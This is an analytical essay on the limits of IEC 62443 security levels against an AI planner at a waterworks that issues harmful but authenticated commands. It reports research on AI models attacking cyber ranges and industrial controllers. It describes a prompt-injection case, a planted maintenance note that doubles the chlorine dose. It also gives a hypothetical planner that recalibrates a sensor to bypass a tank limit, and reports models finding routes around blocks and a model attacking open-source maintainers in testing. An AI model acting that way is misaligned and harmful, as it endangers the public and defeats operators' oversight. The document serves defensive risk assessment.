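If the owner narrowed the range to exclude every dangerous dose, input validation would protect against the engineer, the planner and any outsider who had taken over either account. The component requirement allows this but does not mandate it, because the range only has to suit the type of field. SR 3.5 has no enhancements, so an SL 4 zone can have the same wide range as an SL 1 zone.

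A fixed range has two further weaknesses. First, a value can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. A pump speed that gives the right dose at noon gives far too much at three in the morning, when little water flows through the pipe. A useful limit would have to account for the flow, which goes well beyond checking a field. Second, somebody has to set the range. If the engineer can edit the controller's configuration, she can widen the range before she doubles the dose, with permission for both steps, so the limit protects the plant from her only if somebody else controls it.

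SR 5.4, application partitioning, restricts where a command can go. It requires a control system to be able to separate data, applications and services according to how critical they are, by means such as different hardware, operating systems or network addresses. Typical candidates are emergency systems, control loops, operator stations and engineering stations. The requirement applies from SL 1 and does not become stricter at higher levels.

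Partitioning doesn't stop the doubled dose, because the planner has to reach the dosing loop to do its work, but it can keep the planner away from the system that shuts off dosing in an emergency. That system then still works if the chlorine climbs too high, provided the engineer has no account there either. The owner can get much of the same separation by drawing the zones differently.

SR 3.6 does not help in this case because it applies only when an attack prevents the equipment from operating normally. It then requires outputs to go to a predetermined state, such as switching off or holding the last good value. Here the controller is working normally and accurately holds the doubled dose.

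### Records and monitoring

Once the controller has carried out the command, the remaining requirements concern who finds out. SR 2.8, which applies from SL 1, requires the control system to record security events, including configuration changes, with the time, source and result of each. Whether the system records an ordinary set point change depends on how the owner interprets the event categories, which include "control system events".

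Non-repudiation (SR 2.12) means being able to prove who took an action. For whole systems, the requirement applies to human users from SL 3 and to software and devices from SL 4. The component version in CENELEC's draft applies to human users from SL 1, where it conflicts with the login requirement because a component must identify each person who takes an action but may let a group share an account. ISASecure points out that systems built from SL 1 components may therefore be unable to provide non-repudiation.

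From SL 3 each program has its own identity, and the audit record lists a source, so the owner can usually tell that a command came from the planner. This makes the delay until SL 4 for software less serious. But the required audit fields don't include the model's version or inputs.

Audit logs also give limited protection against the people who control them. From SL 2 upwards, SR 3.9 protects audit records against unauthorised changes, but this doesn't restrain an administrator who has the right to delete them. At SL 4 the system must also be able to write the records to hardware-enforced write-once media, which does help against a malicious administrator. However, CENELEC's draft adds a mechanism for components at every level that lets an authorised user turn off the security log, presumably to match the Cyber Resilience Act. An insider with this right could turn off logging before acting,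 leaving a suspicious gap in the log that wouldn't show what she had done.

A log can also lose entries without anybody deleting them. Many devices overwrite the oldest entries when storage runs out, and CENELEC notes that an adversary might generate a burst of events to erase earlier ones. A warning that storage is nearly full is mandatory only from SL 3. Even without an attack, a planner that sends a command every minute could fill a small log and overwrite the few entries that matter.

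Continuous monitoring (SR 6.2), which begins at SL 2, would not catch the doubled dose. It covers the performance of security mechanisms, so that staff can detect and report breaches promptly, and here every mechanism performed correctly. The login succeeded, the action was permitted, and no file or program had changed.

A simple file check can meet the component version of this requirement. CIP, a project that maintains an open-source Linux platform for industrial products, meets it with AIDE, which checks whether chosen files have changed and logs discrepancies. This helps against someone who tampers with the software. But a set point changes many times a day for good reasons, so a file check would do little to catch a bad one, even if the owner pointed it at the right file.

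SR 3.4, on software and information integrity, has the same limitation. It covers unauthorised changes, meaning changes by someone without the necessary privileges. If the engineer rewrites the dosing logic with her own valid account, the change is authorised, so integrity checks find no violation.

An owner can monitor more than IEC 62443 requires. For example, an alarm on the measured chlorine would catch the doubling, but such alarms are part of running the process, and no security level requires them.

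### A second approver

Only one entry in the catalogue directly addresses a permitted command that could do serious harm. The fourth enhancement of SR 2.1 requires the system to support dual approval, so that a second person has to confirm an action before it takes effect. CENELEC's example in the component version is a change to the set point of a critical industrial process, which is what the engineer is making here. With dual approval active, the controller doesn't apply the doubled dose until a colleague approves it.

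Dual approval is first required at SL 4, which probably makes sense if the expected attacker is an intelligence service that has stolen an operator's password or bribed an operator. But if an assessor puts the engineer at SL 2 because her act takes so little effort, the requirement that would stop her comes two levels higher. If an owner sets a target of SL 2 or SL 3 for use control and installs what the list prescribes, none of those requirements would necessarily stop the doubled dose.

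The third enhancement, supervisor override, loosens the controls at SL 3. It lets a supervisor temporarily lift the restrictions on a user, so that an operator can respond to an emergency without logging out and back in. This is sensible, since a locked screen during a chlorine leak could kill people. It also gives a malicious supervisor a legitimate way around the role limits introduced at SL 2, though the draft describes the override as controlled and audited.

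Suppliers have little reason to build dual approval for the ordinary market. In its assessment against part 4-2, CIP listed supervisor override and dual approval as not applicable, and it treated requirements that begin at SL 3 as out of scope. A manufacturer building a controller on CIP would have to add dual approval itself.

However, the owner can require dual approval without raising the whole target to SL 4. IEC describes the levels as minimum sets of requirements and says the choice of individual requirements and enhancements should follow from the owner's policies and risk assessment. The waterworks can therefore keep SL 2 for use control and add dual approval for changes to the chlorine dose. That would protect better against the engineer than SL 3 without dual approval.

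Dual approval protects only the actions the owner selects. CENELEC's criterion is that the component activates it for the "intended critical functions", so one person can still issue a command the owner overlooked. If the waterworks protects the dose but leaves either its permitted range or the chlorine sensor's calibration unprotected, the engineer can reach the same result by another route. A false calibration would make the controller raise the dose without anyone entering a suspicious set point. A planner might find such a route without looking for it, if changing an unprotected value improved whatever it was trained to improve.

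CENELEC also advises against dual approval where people must respond immediately to protect health, safety or the environment, such as in an emergency shutdown. This exemption is right at most plants, because stopping the process is the safe choice and waiting for a colleague could be fatal. At a waterworks, however, the engineer could use the emergency stop to shut off the chlorine and send undisinfected water to the town without a second approval. A second supply of disinfectant that she can't switch off, or enough stored treated water to last until somebody restarts the dosing, would protect the town from this better than any requirement in part 3-3.

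## When a trusted component is the source of the threat

Dual approval works only if the dosing controller enforces it. If the controller's built-in software applied the doubled dose without waiting for a second approval, the chlorine would rise even if the engineer's colleague refused. The controller is a trusted component, meaning one that the rest of the system relies on and doesn't check. Logins, permissions, range checks and logs depend on the plant's own equipment in the same way.

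A trusted component can do harm in three ways: someone may alter it after delivery, it may arrive with a fault or a hidden function, or it may work as its makers built it and still do damage. Part 4-2 contains most of the measures against alteration, and part 4-1, which covers how suppliers develop products, deals with faults present on delivery. Neither part does much to prevent harm from a component that works as built, and an AI planner is most likely to cause harm this way.

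### What a capability level certifies

The capability level (SL-C) grades the defences a component offers. A controller certified to SL 3 has the functions that part 4-2 requires to protect against a skilled attacker with moderate resources, and that attacker is separate from the controller. In its draft amendment to part 4-2, CENELEC describes SL 2, SL 3 and SL 4 as reducing the risk of "misuse by entities" with given means, skills and motivation, and the component is evidently what they misuse. SL 1 concerns only casual or coincidental misuse. None of the levels grades how likely the component is to harm the plant by itself.

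As a software application, a planner could in principle also be certified to SL 3. An attacker would then find it hard to log in to the planner, replace its files or erase its logs. This protection is worthwhile because anyone who takes over the planner also gets its credentials. But a planner could overdose the water and keep its certificate, because no break-in occurred.

In *Security Lifecycles*, ISAGCA defines a security level more broadly, as the measure of confidence that a system, zone or conduit "is free from vulnerabilities and functions in the intended manner". An overdose is not an intended function, so it would count against the planner under this definition. But the requirements attached to the levels hardly test whether a component does what its owner intends. The draft's definition, a "set of security measures that supports a degree of risk reduction", is closer to how the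 levels work in practice.

Buyers may still assume a certificate covers more than it does. Microchip's guide *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security* recommends certified components because they give owners and integrators more confidence in the security of the finished system. That confidence is reasonable for the component's defences, but the certificate doesn't support extending it to the planner's commands.

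### Alteration after delivery

The system integrity requirements in part 4-2 cover software and information, updates, physical tampering and the boot process. The usual mechanism is a digital signature. The supplier computes a hash, a short number derived from the whole file, and signs it with a private key. The device keeps the matching public key in protected memory as a "root of trust". Before it installs or starts the file, the device computes the hash again and checks it against the signature. If even one byte has changed, the hash is different and the check fails.

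This check works as well for a planner's model as for any other file. A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers produced by training, and the check would detect an intruder's change to even one of them. CENELEC's draft has separate requirements for the supplier's root of trust (CR 3.12) and the asset owner's (CR 3.13). The waterworks could therefore evaluate each model version, sign it with its own key, and set up the planner's computer to start only the versions the waterworks has signed.

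However, the check covers only what somebody has signed. A planner's commands also depend on its instructions, its settings and whatever it reads during the day. The owner can sign the instructions and settings, but nobody can sign maintenance notes that haven't been written yet. If the planner keeps learning on site, its weights change legitimately, and the owner has to keep signing new versions or switch the check off. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the plant has no file to check, so the supplier could replace the model without anyone at the plant noticing.

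A signature also doesn't reveal changes made before signing. In the SolarWinds compromise, the attackers inserted their code while the company was building the update, so the signature was genuine. Part 4-1 is meant to prevent this on the supplier's side, with requirements for securing the development environment (SM-7) and controlling private keys (SM-8).

### Faults on delivery

ISAGCA's summary of part 4-1 lists 47 requirements in eight practices, the largest of which is security management with 13. Part 4-1 grades the supplier's process by maturity, not by security level, so the same process may produce both an SL 1 and an SL 3 product.

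CENELEC has also drafted an amendment to this part, *EN IEC 62443-4-1:2018/prAA:2026* (2026), which calls threat modelling a key concept throughout. In a threat model, the supplier works out where data and users enter the product, what could go wrong at each point, and what the design does about it. The draft's abbreviations include STRIDE, a common threat-modelling checklist: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A permitted command that doubles the chlorine dose fits none of these six categories. The draft also defines a threat scenario as a threat that exploits one or more vulnerabilities, but a planner with valid credentials doesn't need a vulnerability to send such a command.

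A careful supplier could still add the planner's own commands to the threat model. This would fit under security risk management, the ninth practice that the draft introduces. But the supplier has to assume a typical waterworks, and whether a command is dangerous at a particular site depends on the size of the pumps, the flow in the pipes and what else is running.

Many products contain parts that somebody else made. The 2018 edition has one requirement for externally provided components (SM-9) and another for parts that a third party develops to order (SM-10). The embedded-software company Wind River (2023) matches both to practices such as obtaining provenance data (records of where software comes from) and a means of verifying its integrity. CENELEC would delete the separate requirement for parts made to order and count them as third-party components, along with parts from a sister company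 in the same corporation.

The third-party part may be the most important one for a planner, because a supplier of waterworks software will often buy a general AI model and adapt it. The supplier can ask the developer which data and training steps went into the model, but even a complete answer would not tell it what the model will do. The draft's software bill of materials has the same weakness. It may include a component's name, version, origin, licence and known vulnerabilities, which is very useful for looking up published flaws in a software library. For a model, these details identify the file precisely but don't describe its behaviour. If someone had tampered with the training data to teach the model a harmful reaction to a rare input, the bill of materials would not show it.

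Part 4-1 also requires tests of the security requirements, of the protections against modelled threats, and of the product's resistance to intrusion. The draft would sort test modules into four grades. It also defines "authenticated" tests, in which the tester receives valid credentials and so has roughly the same access as the engineer. These tests are still meant to find weaknesses in the product, but the engineer uses the dosing screen as designed.

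When a fault emerges later, the supplier has to assess it, fix it, tell users, and check that the fix doesn't cause new faults. Part 4-1 covers security-related issues, and a supplier may treat a planner's tendency to overdose at low flow as a quality problem instead. A planner's faults are also harder to fix without side effects, because retraining a model may change millions of weights and alter its commands in situations unrelated to the fault. The supplier therefore has to evaluate the whole model again, whereas a programmer can correct one line of a controller's code and test the functions that depend on it.

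Routine upgrades could fall outside the process. CENELEC's definition of security update management covers "software security updates (code changes)". A new model may involve no code changes, and a supplier who releases it because it saves electricity isn't releasing a security update. The owner's change control under part 2-1 may then be the only procedure that applies to it.

### What certifiers check

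ISASecure certifies a supplier's development process and its components separately. *Qualitative Analysis for Validating IEC 62443-4-2 Requirements in DevSecOps* (Göttel, Kabir-Querrec and colleagues, 2023), written by employees of ABB, which sells certified controllers, describes how the two certificates are connected. A supplier needs the process certificate before it can get one for a component. The certifier then examines documents from the product's development, checks each requirement of part 4-2, and scans the product for weaknesses listed in the US National Vulnerability Database. For each requirement, the scheme prescribes a validation activity, which may or may not include an independent test.

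As Göttel and colleagues report, suppliers also tested embedded devices for robustness, looking for programming errors and for failures under a flood of network traffic. According to the revision history of ISASecure's *CSA-100 Certification scheme* (2019), the institute removed this testing from the component scheme in 2019. These tests did not look for malicious code, which the process certificate was supposed to cover. The supplier's own reviews would therefore be the main way to find a hidden function in a finished product. Relying on those reviews is reasonable if the supplier is honest and an outsider planted the function, but it is much weaker protection if the supplier or one of its senior developers did.

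CIP had no input validation test of its own for its Linux platform, so its assessment relied on an outside tester, who sent the platform malformed traffic over four basic network protocols. The platform passed, which is good evidence that malformed messages won't crash the software. But the test didn't cover well-formed messages with harmful contents, such as a command to double a chlorine dose.

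Certificates for high levels also seem to be rare. INCIBE's *IEC 62443-4-2, the need to secure components*, an undated article from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that no device had yet reached a level above 2. An ABB controller line that includes a safety controller received a Level 1 certificate in November 2025, according to ISASecure's list of certified components.

In August, ISA (2026) announced that ISASecure was developing a scheme for high-criticality components with the US National Security Agency (NSA). It is meant for commercial components that the government buys for national security systems. ISA derives it from the existing component scheme, and the NSA has published six further requirements for smart controllers, which the announcement doesn't name. The requirements may well be demanding, but a scheme that starts from part 4-2 will probably still grade mostly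 the component's defences.

Since February 2026, ISASecure's *Automation and Control System Security Assurance (ACSSA) Certification* (2026) has covered a deployed control system together with its owner's policies and procedures, which brings it closer to the owner's problem. An assessor can therefore examine what the owner has built around a planner, even though the requirements are the same ones from parts 2-1, 2-4, 3-2 and 3-3.

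### A component that works as built

All these checks compare a component with a description of what it should be. A signature check compares a file with the one the supplier signed, and a certifier compares a product's functions with a list. CENELEC's draft defines evaluation as determining how far a product "meets its specified requirements". A decade earlier, the lifecycle assessment from ISCI (2014), the institute behind ISASecure, similarly included confirming that a product had met all its security requirements. The assumption is that a bad component differs from a good one in some way that a careful enough inspector can find.

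This is usually true for a dosing controller. Its specification is to hold the dose at the set point, so if malware or a bug makes it do something else, there is a correct version to compare it with. For a planner, only the files have an exact description. The owner gives it an objective and doesn't write down which command it should send in every situation, because an owner who could do that would have little need for a planner.

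Suppose the waterworks asks the planner to keep chlorine and pressure within limits at the lowest cost. Electricity is cheap at night, so the planner fills the storage tank overnight and lets it run nearly empty by evening. One evening a warehouse catches fire and the hydrants run dry. The model file was authentic, the software around it had no bug, and the planner had met its objective every day. But the objective didn't include keeping water in the tank for fires, because every operator knew to do that and nobody had thought to specify it.

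Ordinary software can fail like this, and missing requirements caused accidents long before plants used learned models. But an engineer who reads a controller's logic can see that it doesn't account for the fire reserve. She can't see this in a planner's weights, so she has to test for it, and a tester who hasn't thought of the fire reserve probably won't.

The owner can reduce the problem by adding requirements to the specification, although this does not address harms that nobody foresaw. Once the specification includes a minimum tank level, draining the tank below that level is a defect, and the supplier's testing and defect management apply to it. Whether a harmful planner is faulty or working as built therefore depends on what somebody thought to specify. A separate controller can also easily enforce a minimum level, which is safer than relying on the planner to stay above it.

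| Measure | Altered after delivery | Faulty on delivery | Harmful as built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and boot checks (part 4-2) | Detect it | No help | No help |
| Secure development environment and keys (SM-7, SM-8) | Keep signatures reliable | Keep intruders out of the build | No help |
| Requirements for third-party parts (SM-9) | Help verify the parts | Exclude some bad parts | Little help |
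| Security testing (part 4-1) | No help | Finds many faults | Helps only if somebody specified the harm |
| Defect and update management (part 4-1) | Little help | Corrects known faults | Helps only if the supplier accepts the harm as a defect |
| Limits outside the component, such as a smaller pump | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage |

Signature checks do help indirectly against a planner that is harmful as built. The owner's best evidence about such a planner comes from evaluating a particular version. If the planner's computer starts only versions the owner has signed, a supplier can't replace the model and leave the plant relying on test results for the old one.

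## Whether an AI planner matches any attacker profile

Once the planner's computer starts only versions the waterworks has signed, the owner knows exactly which model is running but still has to decide what kind of attacker it resembles. The security levels describe attackers by their means, resources, skills and motivation, so the obvious method is to score the planner on each attribute and look for a level that fits. Means and skills are the easiest to score, since several organisations tested them in AI models during 2026.

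### Tests on simulated company networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates AI models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that models can attack safely. In one range, "The Last Ones", the model must steal data from a protected database on a company network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), this takes 32 steps, including reconnaissance, credential theft and reverse engineering. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours.

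AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to finish the whole 32-step attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A second range, "Cooling Tower", is closer to a waterworks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but because it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model then solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports. With only ten attempts,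 three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Both ranges are undefended, with nobody watching the network and no penalty for a model that sets off alarms. The model also starts with network access. These are serious limitations for judging whether a stranger could break into a well-run company. The starting access matters less for judging a planner, because the owner gives a planner access to the network.

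In December 2026 AISI reported on a harder range, "Zero Energy", which simulates the IT network of a fictional research company and has stronger security controls than The Last Ones. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI planted no attack path in it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Antipov (2026), in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about 50 dollars.

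AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks, and the range had no human defenders. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

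Zero Energy is an office network, though, so solving it demonstrates only generic skills and not the IACS-specific ones of SL 3.

### Tests and attacks on industrial equipment

In October 2026 the US consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published the results of tests on a mock factory in its laboratory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The testers gave the AI models the boundaries of the network and some general directions, but no engineering documents. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models met all eight objectives. In one run, a model got through the perimeter and started working in the control zone in little more than 16 minutes. In another, a model found a gateway that held authenticated sessions with 14 devices, including every programmable controller it had identified, so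 a single foothold gave it access to all of them.

In the test with the arm, the AI agent obtained administrator rights, mapped the protection zones and motion limits, and moved the arm, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). A human approved each exploit and physical action beforehand. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that Booz Allen chose the objectives and environment and did not name the models, and that nobody has repeated the tests independently. The tests are still the best evidence here on industrial skills because they used real equipment.

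The models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords. By the standard's definitions, they seem to have combined IACS-specific skills with rather simple means, as the engineer at her dosing screen does. None of the four security levels describes this combination.

Real attackers are also using AI against controllers. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, describes attackers who search the internet for Siemens controllers and use AI to write scripts against them. The scripts use a public software library to read and change a controller's memory, configuration and program, and the attackers disguise them as monitoring tools. The targets include safety controllers, and water is among the sectors most affected. The agencies judge that the attackers are doing reconnaissance and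 developing their capabilities to cause disruption later.

The advisory is evidence about people who use AI but still choose the targets themselves. Its main claim is that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write a working attack on a control system. If so, an attacker with generic skills can now have means that used to require a specialist, and the skills column of the definitions is now a less reliable guide to what an attacker can do.

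### What a particular planner can do

These tests measured general AI models that were told to attack something, not planners. In AISI's ranges, the models also had a standard kit of attack tools. A planner at a waterworks might have neither the instructions nor the tools. A small model that a robot maker trained to plan an arm's movements from camera images may be unable to write a script at all, even if it controls the arm well.

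How well an AI plans an attack depends heavily on the model. The security company Frenos tested ten models on planning attacks against industrial systems, in 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and more than 14,000 smaller tests. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, the best non-American one did so in 36.2% of attempts and the best American one in 5.2%. The models planned from information that Frenos supplied, so the percentages are weak evidence of whether a model could carry out its plans.

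Frenos also found that the models sometimes assumed access they did not have. This is a flaw in an outsider's plan, but a planner with an account on the dosing controllers has some of that access.

An owner who wants to sign each model version and keep the planner off the internet will probably choose an open-weight model. AISI's cyber tests put GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model it tested, 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. That suggests a smaller gain in safety than the Frenos figures do, though the two tests measure different things. An owner shouldn't rely on a lag of a few months in a plant that will run for decades.

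If a supplier builds the planner on a general frontier model, the planner probably inherits much of that model's skill at attacking computers, even if nobody at the waterworks wants it. The supplier can limit how the planner uses that skill by withholding tools and refusing certain requests. A fair score for such a planner is sophisticated means and IACS-specific skills, which matches both SL 3 and SL 4 because their rows are identical on these attributes.

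A narrow planner is harder to classify. It may have no knowledge of hacking but better knowledge of the pumps, the tank and the daily pattern of demand than any employee, because it learned from years of records. On PLCnext's reading, advanced knowledge of the plant can be enough for SL 3, so the narrow planner would reach SL 3 as well. Under the definitions' own wording it might not, since knowledge of a plant's flow patterns is hardly a skill with control systems.

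### Resources

Vendors measure an attacker's resources in people and money, but an AI model mostly needs computing time, which is cheap by comparison. At 50 dollars a run, a hundred runs like the fastest one on Zero Energy would cost 5,000 dollars. One person could pay that, even though the attack looks like the work of a skilled team by the vendors' measure. Slower runs probably cost more, and the total presumably leaves out what OpenAI spent on developing the model.

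A model's skill as an attacker also depends on how much computing time it gets. AISI lets models use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) in its ranges, and found that results kept improving up to that limit. The definitions treat skills and resources as separate attributes, which makes sense for people because paying them more doesn't make them more skilled.

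The owner has a good deal of control over the planner's resources. A planner that adjusts one set point a minute needs little computing time, so the owner can cap its daily use, prevent it from starting more copies of itself, and run it on a dedicated computer. These limits keep its resources low, so it has SL 3 skills but SL 2 resources. If the planner runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier controls the cap.

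Unlike an employee, an AI planner can be copied to many plants, so one fault can affect all of them at once. Suppose a supplier sells the same planner to 200 waterworks and updates them all on one night. If the new version handles low flow badly, 200 towns may get the wrong dose before morning, whereas an angry engineer can harm one plant. Each planner has modest resources and none is attacking anybody, but together they could cause more harm than many deliberate attacks would.

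A run that reaches the control zone in 16 minutes leaves a shift supervisor little time to notice anything. The US advisory tells operators to look for connections that resemble automated scripts more than human operators. That is good advice at a plant where only people send commands, but at the waterworks the planner's ordinary traffic would match that description all day.

### Motivation

Motivation is the hardest attribute to score because it depends on why the planner sent a harmful command. In each of the three cases below, the planner uses only permissions it already has.

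An AI planner can cause harm by mistake, for example by doubling a dose because a stuck flow sensor reads twice the true flow. The planner has no motive, and under the IEC 62443 definitions this is a coincidental violation, which falls under SL 1.

Someone can also manipulate the planner through the text it reads. Suppose a contractor with a grudge writes a maintenance note claiming that the chlorine sensor now shows half the true demand and that the dose must be doubled until further notice. If the planner treats the note as an instruction, this is called prompt injection. The contractor has the motive, but he needs no password for the controller and hardly any technical skill, because the planner turns his note into a valid command.

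An AI planner could pursue a goal its supplier did not intend. For example, a supplier trains a planner to cut electricity costs, but the cheapest schedule would let a tank fall below its minimum level. The planner has permission to calibrate the level sensor, so it changes the calibration until the limit no longer takes effect. No outsider told it to do this, and no sensor was faulty.

Whether the unintended goal counts as a motive depends partly on how motivation is defined. The planner has none if motivation requires anger or greed, but software can be highly motivated if the word means how hard an attacker will try before giving up, which is how the vendors seem to use it. In Booz Allen's tests, a local setting blocked a motor start on one run, and a controller at first rejected a stop command. When blocked, the models often changed their method or found another route. The testers had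 told the models to attack, so these results are evidence of persistence but not of an unintended goal.

AI agents acted outside their instructions in 2026. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a test in which the model tried to attack the maintainers of software that others depend on.

AISI has also published an account of unsanctioned behaviour in an exercise that compared two cyber ranges, with seven models and 122 runs in total, and intended to share more as its investigation continued. In the supply-chain test, the model may have treated the maintainers as a permissible route to its goal or lost track of the boundary. Neither explanation requires malice, and a plant would suffer the same damage either way.

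After an incident, the owner can tell the three cases apart by seeing what stops the harmful commands. Repairing the sensor should stop them if the cause was an error, and deleting the note should stop them if it was manipulation. If the planner is pursuing an unintended goal, closing one route may lead it to another with the same result, such as pumping earlier in the day or editing a different limit. The assessors can't use this test to choose a level, because they have to choose before any incident.

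### The lowest level that covers the planner

A cautious rule for an actor whose attributes belong to different levels is to choose the lowest level that covers the actor on every attribute. It is an inference from the wording and not IEC's own, and Annex A of part 3-3 may contain a different one. Written as lists, in the order means, resources, skills, motivation, the three levels for intentional violations are:

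- SL 2 = (simple, low, generic, low)
- SL 3 = (sophisticated, moderate, IACS-specific, moderate)
- SL 4 = (sophisticated, extended, IACS-specific, high)

A level covers an actor if each of its four values is at least as high as the actor's. The lowest level that covers an actor is therefore the highest level that any one of the actor's attributes requires. The retired specialist with one laptop has low resources but IACS-specific skills, so SL 3 is the lowest level that covers him.

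With two possible values for means, three for resources, two for skills and three for motivation, there are 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 possible actors. Only 3 of them match a row exactly. The rule assigns 1 to SL 2, 15 to SL 3 and 20 to SL 4, so most actors end up at the highest level. Even a harmless actor with high motivation and the lowest value for every other attribute would need SL 4. An owner who finds that absurd can weigh the attributes by judgment instead, but would then have no rule to follow.

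Applied to a planner on a frontier model, with moderate resources, the rule gives different answers for the three cases.

| Case | Violation | Means and skills | Motivation | Lowest covering level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Coincidental | Sophisticated, IACS-specific | None | SL 1 by the type of violation, SL 3 by the attributes |
| Manipulation by a contractor | Intentional, by the contractor | His: simple, generic. The planner's: sophisticated, IACS-specific | His: low | SL 2 for the contractor alone, SL 3 for the two together |
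| Unintended goal | Intentional, if persistence counts as intent | Sophisticated, IACS-specific | High, if measured by persistence | SL 4 |

The first row has two answers because SL 1 leaves means, resources and skills blank. If the blanks mean any value, SL 1 covers every accident, including one caused by very capable software. If they mean "none", the planner exceeds SL 1 on all three attributes, and the next level that covers it is SL 3. But SL 3 describes an intentional violation, and the planner intended nothing.

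By the earlier count of requirements, going from SL 1 to SL 3 adds 48 entries, but only 5 of them limit what an authenticated user can do. An owner who chooses SL 3 therefore has many more requirements to meet but gets little more protection against a wrong dose.

### Access is not an attribute

Suppose two actors have identical means, resources, skills and motivation, but one is at home with a laptop and the other is logged in to the dosing controller. The covering rule gives them the same level, as would any other rule based only on those four attributes. Yet the one at home has to get through a firewall and a login, while the other only has to issue one command.

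Adding access as a fifth attribute doesn't solve the problem, because no level specifies a value for it. An assessor could take the missing value to mean "any access". SL 4 would then cover every insider by definition, but its requirements don't protect against all of them. Or the assessor could take it to mean "no access at the start", and then no level would cover the engineer or the planner. The definitions allow both readings, so a target of SL 4 doesn't establish whether the zone can withstand an actor who is already logged in.

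A planner could issue commands its credentials permit, such as changing the dose, or it could try to get around a control, such as by logging in to the emergency shutdown system with a stolen password. The levels are a reasonable guide to the second kind of action. A planner that tries to get into another zone is an outsider to that zone with certain skills, and a higher level there makes the attempt harder. The first kind of action takes no particular skill, and even a very weak model can double the dose.

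Whatever controls Booz Allen's gateway can command 14 devices through sessions that are already open. A planner that sends its commands through such a gateway might officially hold credentials for two controllers but be able to reach all 14 devices.

### Whether the levels are good enough anyway

A zone that meets SL 4, the level meant for a state with extended resources, may still be vulnerable to a faulty dosing program that has authorized access. A defender of the standard could argue that a zone able to withstand a state can also withstand the program, because the program is weaker on every attribute. That reasoning holds when both actors are outside the same firewall, but a weaker actor with access can do things that a stronger outsider can't.

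A better version of the defender's argument is that a state would steal credentials or bribe an employee, so a zone built for SL 4 has to cope with an attacker who has already logged in. IEC first requires dual approval at SL 4, which suggests that the drafters had considered this. The argument succeeds only if the owner requires dual approval for every command that could do serious harm, which is hardly practical for a planner that sends such a command every minute.

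Others would say that the planner is a tool rather than an actor, and that the attacker is whoever misuses it. This fits the railway groups' definition of an attacker as a person, group or organisation. It is clearly the right description of the case of the contractor with the misleading note, so the assessors should list him as a threat source, with the planner as the route.

Assessors will underestimate the attacker who misuses the planner if they score only his own attributes. His generic skills and low resources put him at SL 2, yet he achieves what would otherwise take access to the dosing controls and some knowledge of the process. Counting the planner as part of his means raises him to SL 3. His access is still hard to score, because he has none of his own and uses the planner's. Treating the planner as an attacker's tool also doesn't explain the other two cases, which have no attacker.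 Nobody misused the planner that relied on a stuck sensor or asked the planner to recalibrate the tank.

The third objection is that errors belong to safety engineering, which has handled faulty sensors and bad control logic for decades and has much better methods for them than a security standard does. This objection has considerable merit, because the measures that work best against a wrong dose, such as the smaller pump, come from safety engineering.

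The series does not leave errors entirely to safety engineers, however, because SL 1 covers coincidental violations. Safety engineers also rely on failure rates, and a planner's failure rate is unknown and may change with every version. A planner with a badly chosen objective might also work around a safeguard that the engineers counted as independent, which a stuck valve would not do. Dividing the work between the security and safety teams also leaves a gap, because the security team can regard the planner's commands as legitimate since they are authenticated, and the safety team can regard them as somebody else's problem since they come from an authenticated source.

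Of the three replies, SL 4 is strongest for an unintended goal, the tool view for manipulation, and safety engineering for error. The owner of a planner has to prepare for all three kinds of failure, because any of them can happen through the same account and the owner can't know in advance which to expect.

### When the model improves

All these scores describe a planner at one moment. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models complete with 80% reliability, measured in human working time, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Task length grows about sixfold in a year at the newer rate and nearly threefold at the older one. AISI fitted these curves to a small number of models and doesn't offer them as a forecast, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than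 either trend.

An AI model's cyber capabilities can improve quickly and without a new product name. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved the industrial range that its predecessor had failed. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that internal evaluations "over the past few days" led the company to conclude that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still unreleased.

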